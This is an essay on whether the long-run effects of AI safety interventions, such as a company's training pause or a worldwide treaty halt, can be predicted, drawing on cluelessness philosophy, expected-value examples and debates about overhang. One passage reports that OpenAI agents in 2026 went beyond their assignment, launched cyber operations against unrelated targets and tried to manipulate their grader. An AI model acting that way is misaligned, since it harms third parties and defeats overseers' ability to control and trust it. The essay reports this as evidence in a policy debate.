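# The long-run effects of AI safety interventions, and whether they can be predicted well enough to act on

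## What has to be predicted before an intervention can be judged

An AI safety intervention is an act meant to lower the risk from advanced AI. People who propose such acts mostly want to prevent human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The acts range from small ones, such as a research grant, to ones that would reshape world politics. Their defenders nearly always justify them by their effects over decades or longer, which people are not obviously good at predicting. Critics doubt that anyone can predict even whether a given intervention will do more good than harm.

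Suppose the managers of a company that builds AI models are considering a six-month halt to its largest training run, the months of computation in which a model learns from data. They would use the time to improve security and alignment (getting an AI system to act as its makers intend), while every other company kept training. Smaller pauses have already happened. OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models in August 2026, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, and Anthropic later delayed its next run by at least six weeks, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

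Another intervention would have governments halt such training worldwide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty for this from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a little below the scale of many near-frontier models of 2025. The coalition would also monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, restrict research that leads towards superintelligence (AI far better than humans at every mental task), and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 high-end AI chips outside monitored facilities. The halt could last decades. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023),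 also relied on a ceiling on computation.

A pause by one company and a worldwide halt would stop the same sort of training run, but they have little else in common. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might take around six months for the nearest Chinese company to catch up. A company that paused alone would have less time, since its American rivals are rarely more than a few months behind. A worldwide halt, if it works, would stop those rivals too, but it has far greater drawbacks. Scher and colleagues concede that it would forgo useful AI, open some paths to authoritarian rule and give up the American lead.

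Halting is only one kind of intervention. Technical researchers look for ways to make AI systems behave as intended, or to see what goes on inside them. Security work protects a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, from theft. A developer can finish a model and withhold it from the public. Laws can require companies to assess risks, submit to outside tests, or wait before they use a new model to build the next one. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, calls for all three in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Campaigners try to create public demand for such laws. Some people start or join an AI company because they hope to build more carefully than its rivals and get them to follow. Greaves and Tarsney (2023) discuss indirect routes, such as better schooling or more professional forecasters, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*.

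### From the stopped run to the long-run future

The managers have to predict three things, each of which depends on the one before. The first is the immediate effect, which is that the run stops. The second is the effect on the field, meaning how AI research and governance develop over the following years, including whether security improves, whether rivals slow down or take the lead, and whether legislators take notice. The third is the long-run effect, meaning whether those changes in the field make catastrophe less likely, and what sort of future follows if catastrophe is avoided.

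The managers can be nearly certain of the immediate effect, because they control the computers, but they can't be as certain of later effects. A six-week delay at one company, for example, doesn't necessarily delay dangerous capabilities by six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, dangerous capabilities arrived a median of only two to three days later, because the company's research would continue during the delay. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The figure is a model's output rather than a measurement, and it covers only timing, whereas Anthropic gave better security and alignment as its reasons for the delay.

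Even the immediate effect of the worldwide halt is uncertain, because governments might sign and then cheat. Scher and colleagues make verification a key part of their treaty for this reason. But if the halt held, its effect on the pace of the field would be easier to predict than the effect of one company halting, because no competitor would keep working and overtake those that stopped.

An invented example shows how quickly confidence drains away along such a chain. Suppose the managers think it 80% likely that the run stops and stays stopped, 80% likely that a stop makes the field more careful, and 80% likely that a more careful field lowers the risk of catastrophe. If the links are independent, the probability that all of them hold is

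0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512,

or about a half. Making the first link certain would only raise this to 0.64. Independence matters here, because links can fail together. If all three fail in exactly the same circumstances, the chain holds with probability 0.8; if no two of them ever fail together, the failures add up to 0.6 and the chain holds with probability 0.4. (If each 80% already takes for granted that the earlier links held, the answer is 0.512 without any further assumption.)

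In the other 49% of cases, where the chain breaks, the halt might do nothing, help by a route that nobody listed, or make things worse. The multiplication doesn't show how likely each of these outcomes is.

### Only one history happens

The effect of a halt is the difference between two histories, one with the halt and one without it, and only one of them takes place. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. A textbook chapter, *8.2 Problem of causal inference*, gives the example of Joyce, a patient who gets the standard treatment and lives another four years. With a new kind of surgery, she would have died after one. Her doctors see only the first outcome, so they can't observe how the choice of treatment affected her survival.

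Medical researchers get around this problem by giving one treatment to some patients at random and another to the rest, then comparing the average outcomes. Governments that halt AI training everywhere can't run such a trial, because no comparison group is left. If only one company halts, its rivals keep training, but their behavior doesn't show what would have happened without the halt, because they react to it. A rival may speed up because it sees an opening, or slow down because its own staff ask why it hasn't paused too.

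This problem can arise even with the small question of whether a company paused at all. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date of its delayed run. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had just finished a round of training and would have spent those weeks on later stages of the work anyway. If so, events would have gone nearly the same way without the pause.

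Amodei makes a much larger claim of this form when he writes that Anthropic was founded on the idea that a careful company could reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which it didn't exist. He has some evidence for one part of the mechanism. When job candidates turn down another company and tell it they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, that company tends to become interested in the practice. He also grants that being ahead "accelerates the field", and concludes that the track record bears out the strategy on balance. It's hard to see how the track record could settle the claim by itself, because it covers only the world in which Anthropic exists.

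Greaves and Tarsney note that the further ahead one looks, the harder it is to predict either what the world would be like without an intervention or what the intervention would change. They make an exception for extinction, because it is permanent. We can predict that the year 2500 will be very different if there are no people in it, even if we can't predict its politics. So to compare the world with and without an intervention, the managers only need a reason to think that catastrophe is more likely in one than in the other. This is easier than describing both in full, but still not trivial.

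### Size and sign

People may be able to predict whether an effect will be good or bad (its sign) but have little hope of predicting its size, or vice versa. For example, Greaves and Tarsney think that better education would probably lower the risks from technology, through better-informed voters and more capable scientists and officials, but they are less clear about how much.

Economic growth is the opposite sort of case. The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that faster growth makes humanity safer because it shortens the dangerous period between inventing destructive technologies and learning to control them. Greaves and Tarsney reply that this is only one factor. If the danger from AI depends on the values of whoever is most powerful when it arrives, and those values tend to improve over time, then faster growth could raise the risk by bringing AI sooner, when those values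 are worse. They find it unclear whether faster growth raises or lowers the risk overall.

Like growth, a worldwide halt would have effects that almost nobody would call small, but people disagree about whether they would be good. One company's halt may have small effects, and it is unclear whether they would be good or bad. If the company's managers knew that a halt would help, but not by how much, they would only have to judge whether it would help enough to be worth doing. When they don't know whether it would help or harm, they can't say whether they should bring it about or prevent it. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness.

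### Credence and expected value

People rarely know the sign for certain, so they usually work with probabilities. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, so someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain thinks rain is 70% likely. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The standard rule is to choose the act with the highest expected value.

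An argument from the comments on StanislavKrym's post makes a handy two-outcome example. The commenter, RogerDearnaley, supposes that advanced AI has about an 80% chance of going right if a careful company builds it quickly, and about 60% if one of its rivals does. Give a good outcome the value 1 and catastrophe the value 0. Then:

- carrying on has expected value 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8;
- stopping alone has expected value 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

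By the rule the careful company should carry on, even though it thinks its own work has a one in five chance of ending in catastrophe. (With only two outcomes the choice of 1 and 0 makes no difference, since the better act is simply the one that makes the good outcome more likely. Once there are three or more, it matters how much better each one is than the next.)

The calculation leaves out any effect of stopping on the rivals. Suppose they would also stop with probability *p*, and that a joint halt would raise the probability of a good outcome to 0.9. Stopping then gives a probability of 0.9*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*), which exceeds the 0.8 from carrying on only if *p* is above two thirds. A manager who revised *p* from 0.6 to 0.7 should therefore switch from carrying on to stopping. These figures are made up, but real decisions are also sensitive to *p*, which is part of the effect on the field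 and which nobody has a good way of measuring.

The "sign" of an act can also mean the sign of its expected effect, given what people know at the time. An act with a positive expected effect can still turn out badly, just as a sensible bet can lose, but the managers can only choose based on the expected sign.

### Why the long run counts for so much

All this would matter less if the distant future were a minor part of the sum. On some moral views it is nearly the whole of it. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, point out that recorded history covers about 5,000 years, while a species that lasts as long as a typical mammal would have over 200,000 years to go, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion. Thornley, in *Summary*, a short account of their paper, turns this into a number. Take a mere 0.1% chance that humanity survives the full billion years,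 with ten billion lives per century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so the expected number of future lives is

0.001 × 10⁷ × 10¹⁰ = 10¹⁴,

or 100 trillion. Anyone who counts all of these people equally, wherever they fall in time, will find that a tiny change in the probability of extinction outweighs almost anything that happens this decade. A one-in-a-million reduction is worth 100 million lives in expectation.

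How the long-run benefits of an intervention compare with the near-term ones depends on the estimated number of future lives. Greaves and MacAskill think that 10²⁴ is the least one can reasonably expect, because people might settle space or create digital minds. They estimate that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut the risk of extinction over the next century by about 1 in 2.2 million, which on their figure comes to about 200 million future lives per $100. The best charities that work on present problems save about 0.025 lives for the same money. If the number of future lives is 10¹⁴, the health spending saves only about 0.018 per $100, slightly less than the charities do. At 10¹⁶, which Greaves and Tarsney call a typical lower-end estimate, it saves about 70 times as many as the charities. So the long-run benefits are much larger on most of the estimates used by advocates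 of prioritizing the long run, but the result is less certain than the largest estimates imply.

If a halt raises the risk of extinction by one in a million because a careless rival takes the lead, the same multiplication gives an expected loss of 100 million lives. Caring about the far future greatly increases both the value of helpful interventions and the damage from harmful ones, but it doesn't help anyone tell which are which.

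Many people don't accept the premise. Some think that morality is about making people's lives go well, and that nothing is lost when good lives never begin. Thornley replies on behalf of Greaves and MacAskill that advanced AI could also affect how well future people live, whoever they turn out to be, and that this matters on any plausible moral view.

Others care mainly about people alive now. For them, Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* makes a case for reducing catastrophic risk that doesn't count future generations. It combines published estimates of the risk over the next century, 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war, into at least a 17% chance that some such event kills five billion people or more. Spread evenly over time, this gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying that way in the next decade, roughly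 ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. AI accounts for more than half of it. Shulman and Thornley admit that the estimates are speculative, but the argument doesn't depend on exact figures, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies government spending to reduce risks of this size.

Someone who counts only what happens to the present generation has less to predict, but they still have to predict how an intervention affects the field. Whether a six-month halt makes the next twenty years safer, for example, still depends on what rivals do during the halt.

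## Two kinds of ignorance about distant effects

The managers can't foresee what rivals would do during a halt. They also can't foresee how the halt would affect when their engineers go home, whom those engineers meet and so, a few generations on, who is alive. Philosophers first raised the problem of cluelessness about effects like these, which nobody could ever trace. Many now think such effects don't undermine a decision, and that the problem comes from effects people can partly foresee.

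Much of the debate goes back to James Lenman's *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), which attacks consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong entirely because of its consequences. Lenman argued that consequentialists must count all of an act's long-run effects, but that we have almost no idea what those effects are, so the theory can't guide anyone. The effects are hard to predict partly because acts such as killing someone or having a child change who exists in later generations, and because some causal systems are extremely sensitive to tiny changes in their starting conditions.

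*The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* (Cowen, 2006) retells one of Lenman's cases. The planners of D-Day must choose between two French beaches. One is probably much better for defeating Hitler, but they have no idea which. The only difference they know of is that landing at the first beach will break a dog's leg. Lenman thinks this gives them at best an extremely weak reason to choose the second. If nearly every choice has enormous effects we can't foresee, most of the benefits we can foresee seem to give us similarly weak reasons to act.

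Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), shows that even a trivial act can have such effects. Suppose she stops on her way home to help an old lady across the road. This changes the timing of the rest of both their journeys, so they delay or speed up other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a change of seconds almost certainly means that a different sperm fertilizes the egg. A different child is then born, who lives a different life and has different descendants.

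The problem also affects non-consequentialists, since any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight. It may even be worse for people who think morality mainly forbids doing harm. Friederich (2025) notes in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* that Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill have argued that such people face paralysis, because anything they do could cause terrible harm to somebody in the distant future.

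### Ripples and cancellation

One old answer is that an act's effects fade over time. G. E. Moore suggested in 1903 that, after enough time, an act probably leaves only trivial changes spread over a wide area. In 1973, J. J. C. Smart was more confident and compared remote consequences to the "furthermost ripples on a pond".

Greaves replies that the effects of helping an old lady across a road don't fade like ripples, because the act affects which people are born later. The difference between what one child does in a lifetime and what another child would have done is usually far bigger than the benefit to the old lady. The number of people whose identity depends on the act also grows with each generation.

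If an act's effects stay large, we shouldn't expect the good and bad ones to balance out. Suppose an act has 10,000 later effects, each equally likely to make the world one unit better or one unit worse, independently of the rest. Greaves points out that this is a random walk, whose expected distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of steps. The distance is about 80 units for 10,000 effects and about 800 for a million. The average per effect shrinks towards zero, which may be what people mean when they say that things balance out, but the total is what counts. A foreseeable benefit of one unit decides whether the act turns out for the better only when the 10,000 effects add up to exactly zero, which happens less than 1% of the time.

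She concludes that we can never be much more than 50% confident that one act will in fact turn out better than another. (This assumes that there is a fact about how all of later history would have gone under each choice. Hájek, in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, calls a presupposition of this sort startling.)

Greaves and Friederich both associate the balancing-out answer with Cowen, but he writes that we can't count on even most small disturbances to cancel out. His main reply is that some immediate benefits are big enough to act on anyway. Nobody would let a suicide bomber set off a nuclear device in Manhattan just because one of the people saved might have a future Hitler among their descendants. If planners were choosing between two landing beaches, and landing at one would kill a hundred civilians, they should obviously choose the other. If it would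 only injure a dog, the injury seems not to matter, because we can only compare the beaches roughly, and a small bonus doesn't break a rough tie. In the same way, most people who can't rank Beethoven against Mozart wouldn't change their minds over one newly discovered two-minute piano piece.

This helps more with the bomber than with an AI halt. Preventing catastrophe is a big enough goal, but Cowen warns that we can know which goals are big without knowing how to reach them. He compares picking a policy to betting on a slightly crooked roulette wheel, where you should back the favored number even though you will usually lose.

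### Simple cluelessness

Greaves accepts that the unforeseeable effects will probably far outweigh the foreseeable ones, but she denies that this matters to someone choosing by expected value.

Take a story in which helping the old lady leads, by some long route, to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century who would otherwise never have existed. Let *p* be your credence in this story, and let *q* be your credence in its mirror image, in which walking past her leads to the dictator. If the dictator does an amount of harm *D*, the two stories together change the expected value of helping, compared with walking past, by

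(*q* − *p*) × *D*.

Greaves argues that every story of one sort has a precise and equally plausible counterpart of the other sort. So *p* equals *q*, and the contribution is zero however large *D* is. The same is true of every other effect of this kind, so the choice depends only on the foreseeable effects. This is simple cluelessness, where you don't know the distant effects but have no reason to expect them to favor either option.

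Lenman had anticipated this move and rejected it. The move relies on some version of the Principle of Indifference, the rule that you should give equal credence to possibilities when you have no more reason to believe one than another. Without restrictions, the rule contradicts itself. Suppose you know only that someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and that each cover has a single color. Red gets a probability of 1/2 if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but 1/*n* if they are the *n* colors a cover might have.

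Greaves replies that this refutes only the unrestricted rule. Someone who refused all such reasoning couldn't even give heads a probability of 1/2 when a stranger tosses an unfamiliar coin. They would also have no grounds for following much medical advice, because researchers who turn trial results into probabilities usually start from an assumption that favors no answer in advance. She admits that nobody knows how to state the right restriction. This is a real gap, but it doesn't seem to affect her own case, because the two stories about the dictator differ only in which act they begin with, whereas the book example offers no obvious way to divide the colors.

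Others defend consequentialism without relying on indifference. Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for consequentialists*, argues from statistical theory that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, which is enough reason to recommend them. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares Lenman's argument with scepticism about the external world. Most people don't stop believing in a real world because a sceptic says they can't know what it is like, so it would be odd to give up consequentialism on similar grounds. This comparison may save the theory, but it doesn't help the managers decide what to do.

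### Complex cluelessness

Greaves thinks that a harder problem remains, which she calls complex cluelessness. It arises with a pair of acts, A and B, when three conditions hold:

- there are some reasons to think that A's unforeseeable consequences would systematically tend to be substantially better than B's;
- there are also some reasons to think that B's would systematically tend to be substantially better than A's;
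- it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against one another.

Greaves's main example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that gives out insecticide-treated bed nets. Charity evaluators rank it highly, and the standard calculation behind the ranking counts only the deaths the charity prevents among children under five. But a child who survives adds one person to the population for perhaps sixty years, and may go on to have children. Lower child mortality also changes how many children other families choose to have. Together, these effects could easily matter more than the benefit to the child. If the world is badly overpopulated, they could outweigh that benefit and make the donation harmful, and Greaves thinks we can neither dismiss this possibility nor be confident of it. Emily Clough worries separately that when outsiders pay for health care, governments may provide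 less of it and citizens may stop demanding it.

Assigning equal credences doesn't help here, because the arguments that there are too many people rest on different evidence from the arguments that there are too few, and could easily differ from them in strength. Also, no one thinks you must be exactly 50% confident of a claim whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive.

Some people react by donating much less than they otherwise would, or nothing. Greaves takes their discomfort seriously but isn't sure it is justified, because her three conditions also fit a government deciding whether to raise taxes and a person deciding whether to have children or give up caffeine. Most people make such choices without that discomfort. She says that either the donors are overreacting or the three conditions don't capture what is bothering them.

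### Sensitive and insensitive causes

Friederich tries to explain why the two cases are so different using a distinction that James Woodward developed from David Lewis's work. A cause is insensitive if it would still produce its effect in somewhat different circumstances. For example, a light switch turns on the lamp whatever the weather and whoever is in the room, and smoking causes cancer in people with all sorts of histories. A sensitive cause produces its effect only if many other circumstances are just right.

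Suppose the old lady's crossing holds up traffic, and as a result two people meet and later have a son called Max. Max wouldn't exist without the help, but he also wouldn't exist if any of countless drivers had left home a minute earlier, so it is arbitrary to single out the help as "the" cause of him. Friederich adds that if we held people responsible for effects like this, everyone would be responsible for nearly everything. *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, a paper on the butterfly effect, makes a related point. In a chaotic system, a later event can depend on a tiny earlier one, in the sense that it wouldn't have happened otherwise, even though the earlier event didn't make it any more probable. Expected values are calculated from the probabilities, so this kind of dependence doesn't affect them.

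On this account, simple cluelessness typically involves sensitive causes, while complex cluelessness typically involves insensitive ones. To have a reason to expect good or bad effects from an act, you need at least a rough idea of how the act would cause them, and that requires a mechanism that would work in a range of circumstances. A couple wondering whether children would make them happy can look at how children have affected other couples, but may still be unable to weigh the sense of purpose against the money worries.

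The match isn't perfect, and Friederich gives an exception himself. Alice is hurrying to catch a boat and comes to a fork with no signpost. Her choice of road determines whether she gets there in time, and this effect is quite insensitive, but she has no reason to favor either road, so her cluelessness is simple. In practice, it helps that insensitive effects leave patterns people can study.

Friederich uses this to defend the malaria nets by splitting Greaves's worry into three versions. The first is that saving lives in poor countries generally leads to ecological collapse. Friederich replies that people have predicted such a collapse since at least the 1940s, while life expectancy has risen and child mortality and extreme poverty have fallen. The second is that the charity regularly does some kind of damage where it works. The charity evaluator GiveWell checked four possible kinds: insecticide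 resistance in mosquitoes, harm to local net sellers, unequal treatment within communities, and the loss of skilled workers to the charity. It judged that none was likely to outweigh the benefits. The third is that one particular net might save a child who grows up to be a brutal military leader. Friederich sets this aside as the simple kind of ignorance, as in the dictator story.

I would concede more to him on the last two versions than on the first. A few decades of good figures are evidence against an imminent collapse, but only weak evidence about population over the next few centuries, when much of the value may lie.

 

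### Why attempts to shape the long run can backfire

Hilary Greaves suggested in a 2020 lecture that people troubled by complex cluelessness should choose acts that aim at the far future from the start, such as efforts to prevent extinction. Friederich thinks this can make the problem worse. People can affect the world a hundred years from now only by starting a chain of insensitive causes today and hoping that it runs as planned. Each link in the chain also connects to other insensitive causes that can push the result the other way.

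His most detailed example is research on solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Scientists would tell policymakers whether it works, and governments could then use it to lower temperatures. But once policymakers see it as a real option, they may try less hard to cut emissions, and the planet could end up warmer than if nobody had done the research. The particles would also change rainfall. Researchers can check a charity's side effects against its past record, but even a small trial to learn the side effects of geoengineering might weaken the will to cut emissions.

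Cuts in nuclear arsenals could raise the risk of nuclear war, because a country with fewer weapons is less able to retaliate and so is a more tempting target for a first strike. A developer that races to beat less careful rivals to advanced AI may cause someone to build it before researchers agree on how to keep it from going badly wrong.

These examples show that attempts to shape the long run can backfire for reasons that would hold in many circumstances. They don't show that such attempts do more harm than good on average, and Friederich doesn't claim that they do. He accepts that focusing on the long run is defensible if the present is an unusually dangerous time, or if people now can determine the values of the distant future. He only denies that this focus avoids complex cluelessness, and he finds it surprisingly hard to think of an action to prevent extinction that has no risk of backfiring.

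### Sorting the effects of a six-month halt

The managers can sort many effects of their halt by asking what would change if they began it on Tuesday instead of Monday. Different engineers would catch different trains, and within a few generations a different set of people would be alive. The managers have no reason to expect the Tuesday people to be better than the Monday people, or either group to be better than the people who would live if training continued. These differences therefore add nothing to the expected value of halting, however large their consequences.

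Rivals' reactions, on the other hand, don't depend on which day the halt begins. A rival might use the halt to take the lead, or its own staff might press it to stop too. Legislators might take the halt as proof that the danger is real and pass a law, or as proof that companies can regulate themselves and need no law. The managers have reasons to expect each of these reactions, which would have opposing effects, and there is no agreed method for weighing them. This is complex cluelessness, and the managers can't ignore it as they can the trains.

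Both kinds of cluelessness can apply to the same people. We face complex cluelessness about how legislators in general would respond to a halt, but simple cluelessness about whether one senator would miss a vote because a journalist's call about the halt made her late, even if her vote would have decided the law.

### Is the difference only one of degree?

Some critics doubt that pure cases of simple cluelessness exist, because there is nearly always some reason to expect better effects from one choice, and it is nearly always a bit unclear how to weigh that reason. If you are choosing between two chairs, for example, one is probably a little closer, or older and more likely to have splinters, or nearer to a conversation you might overhear. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a short discussion note, also argues that Greaves's distinction fails, and concludes that cluelessness is a bigger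 problem than she believes.

Friederich concedes some of this. Helping the old lady does change the probability that you will be friends with her in five years, so the probabilities of the unforeseeable effects aren't all exactly equal. He therefore loosens the definition of simple cluelessness to require only that you have no reason to think either act's unforeseeable consequences would tend to be *substantially* better. Splinters don't meet that standard. Friederich also grants that the line between sensitive and insensitive causes is vague, and that someone may lean slightly towards one act while still finding the reasons hard to weigh. He is happy to call this "complex uncertainty" instead. The managers face the same difficulty under either name, so it doesn't depend on a sharp line.

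Another objection accepts the contrast but attributes it to how easily a credence would change. A credence is resilient if further evidence or thought would hardly change it, and fragile if they would change it a lot. Your even odds on whether halting or not halting leads to a 22nd-century dictator are resilient because no amount of study would shift them. The managers' credence that rivals would also stop is fragile because a week of phone calls might change it a lot. On this view, complex cluelessness is just a fragile credence about something important, so the managers should investigate for as long as it is worth the effort and then act on their best guess.

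The invented figures from the two-outcome example can illustrate the value of inquiring before deciding. Carrying on scored 0.8, and the score for stopping rose with *p*, the probability that rivals would stop as well. With *p* at 0.6, stopping scores 0.78, so the managers should carry on. Now suppose that inquiries would move *p* to either 0.4 or 0.8, with equal probability. If *p* fell to 0.4, they would still carry on and score 0.8, but if it rose to 0.8, they would stop and score 0.84. Inquiring first therefore gives an expected score of 0.82, two percentage points better than acting at once.

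*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends a similar attitude. It distinguishes finding a question difficult from being clueless about it, which means holding that nobody could realistically form a reasonable judgment on it, however carefully they investigated. The essay calls that an extremely strong claim to settle in advance. It is also stronger than Greaves's three conditions, which require only that it be unclear how to weigh the considerations.

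Fragility doesn't explain everything, though, because some of the most important questions seem both complex and resilient. People have argued for centuries about how to weigh one person's agony against many people's minor pains, and another year of argument probably wouldn't change anyone's view much. *Simplifying cluelessness* (Trammell 2019) argues, without relying on sets of probabilities, that there is a real problem here that the standard tools of probability and expected value can't handle. A person's guesses may also do no better than a coin toss for some stretch of an inquiry, and nobody knows how long that stretch lasts for a question like whether a halt makes catastrophe less likely. Managers could still be in that stretch when they have to decide.

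## How a pause could lower or raise the risk

Even after studying their rivals for months, the managers might not know whether a halt would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, because it would affect that risk in several ways at once. Most of the debate concerns five of these effects. A pause gives people time for safety research and lawmaking, but it may also keep safety researchers from the models they most need to study. Chips and methods may accumulate during the pause, and work may move to less careful developers. People who see the pause will also form opinions about whether to try another.

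Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, set out much of the case against pausing in 2023, when campaigners wanted governments to ban any model stronger than OpenAI's GPT-4. She argued that such a ban would probably do more harm than good. Governments never imposed the ban, and events in the three years since have tested some of her premises.

### Time for research and law

Supporters of a pause mostly want time for researchers to improve alignment and security and for legislators to write rules, so that developers can apply both when training resumes. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, treats holding back capabilities as one of three factors in developing advanced AI safely, along with progress in safety and the evaluation of risk. A pause that improves neither safety nor risk evaluation only postpones the danger.

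The case for a pause is strongest if the world is badly unprepared. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're Not Ready*, saw a more than 10% chance that AI would transform the world within a few years, and thought adequate protections could not be ready in time if it did. Good security could take years to build, and nobody could predict when the breakthroughs needed for alignment would come, so even decades might be too short. He would have had the world pause immediately if the choice had been his alone. He disclosed a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse, Anthropic's president. Laws and treaties are also slow. Nuclear arms talks can take years to begin and another three or four to finish.

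Opponents reply that a delay may gain very little time. Anthropic's six-week delay, for example, gained only a few days in Lifland's model. Whatever time there is must also be used for the right work. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei himself thinks a slower pace is worthwhile only if companies use it to strengthen safeguards. He names four uses: better day-to-day operations, alignment, testing, and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model).

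Anthropic's delay is a little evidence that a company will do such work. The delay helped Anthropic find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reported. The company had also moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work over the preceding months and was moving more than a hundred others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

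These figures come from the company, and they don't show how serious the flaws were or how many its staff would have found anyway. They are also better evidence about security than about alignment. A security team can count the flaws it has fixed, and more people will usually fix more of them. Nobody knows which discoveries would make superintelligence safe, so nobody can tell how much of that problem six weeks or even six years of work would solve.

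### What safety researchers can study

Belrose mainly objected that a pause would damage safety research. Researchers make progress by trying an idea on a model, seeing where it fails and correcting it. If governments had banned anything stronger than GPT-4, researchers could have tested ideas only on GPT-4 and weaker models, which in her view already behaved well. The researchers would have learned little about the problems of stronger models.

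Belrose cited the period before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general AI system to experiment on and mostly produced theory. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which led that work, later conceded that its efforts had failed. Belrose expected a pause to bring back those conditions, leaving researchers to build on plausible mistakes with no experiments to correct them.

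Her critics answered that one failed approach doesn't show that the next will succeed, since the problem may be very hard. They also doubted that a polite model had taken on its makers' goals. Karnofsky thought that researchers could already learn a huge amount from the models of 2023, so they wouldn't soon have run out of things to study.

Later events support part of her argument but not all of it. In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) reportedly went beyond their assignment and launched cyber operations against unrelated targets. They also tried to manipulate the system that was grading them. GPT-4 couldn't have done this, so researchers with only GPT-4 to study couldn't have learned from this kind of misbehavior, as Belrose would have predicted. But the incident is evidence against her claim that alignment was keeping up with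 capabilities. It also weakens her objection to a pause that starts now, because researchers would still have models capable enough to misbehave in instructive ways.

A pause needn't keep new models from safety researchers. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable. Mynavi News reports that staff can still use the model for security and safety research during that time if the company has judged it safe to run internally. Two weeks is very short, but the rule gives safety researchers time with the model before it can be used to help develop more capable ones.

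### Overhang

Overhang is the build-up of chips and methods during a pause, which could allow a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends. Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would keep doubling every two and a half years, as it did between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after a twenty-year pause. If governments then ended the pause all at once, developers could train models far beyond any that people had studied.

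A jump in AI capabilities after a pause would give safety researchers less time with each new generation of models, as *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* explains, and society would have less time to get used to each one. If such a jump were certain, it might be safer not to pause and to let the shortage of computing power keep progress smooth.

To find out how often this happens, Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, imagined a five-year worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities and looked for parallels in other technologies that depend heavily on one input, such as engines for vehicles or steel for large structures. According to AI Impacts, he found none.

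Later discussion turned up two possible exceptions. Heninger conceded that land speed records showed something like overhang, but the gains didn't last, and few people put much effort into breaking those records. The United States Navy may have shown something similar between the world wars, but the navies of the other great powers didn't, and the size of a navy depends more on the international situation than on shipbuilding technology. He still concluded that overhang is uncommon.

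A reader of the version on the AI Impacts blog raised the best objection. Many technologies may avoid overhang because they are limited by research into the technology itself, so nothing builds up if that research stops. AI may instead be limited by computing power, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone trains frontier models. Heninger's result is a good reason to expect less overhang than Belrose did, but his cases may differ from AI in this important way.

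The length of the pause also matters. Six months is a fifth of Belrose's doubling time, so a dollar would buy only about 15% more computing power at the end of the managers' halt than at the beginning. Her critics added that nobody was proposing to end a long pause by lifting all limits at once. She replied that politicians might end it hastily anyway, and that even a gradual return would release improvements faster than they would have come without a pause.

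Methods can also accumulate during a pause, especially if a ban covers only the largest training runs. OpenAI recently published figures for its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released nearly three years apart, scored about the same. The blogger thezvi concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's progress over that period came almost entirely from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer. The figures come from a small amount of text, and a measurement error may explain part of the pattern. If they are roughly right, much of the next three years' progress might have happened even under a 2023 ban on bigger pretraining runs.

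Belrose worried about jumps partly because she expected capabilities to grow gradually without a pause, so that well-tested models could help researchers align slightly better ones. The Straits Times reports that in November 2026 the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That speedup isn't a sudden jump, but if AI increasingly speeds up its own development, progress may not stay gradual even without a pause. In that case, a pause would have less gradual progress to disrupt.

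### Work that moves elsewhere

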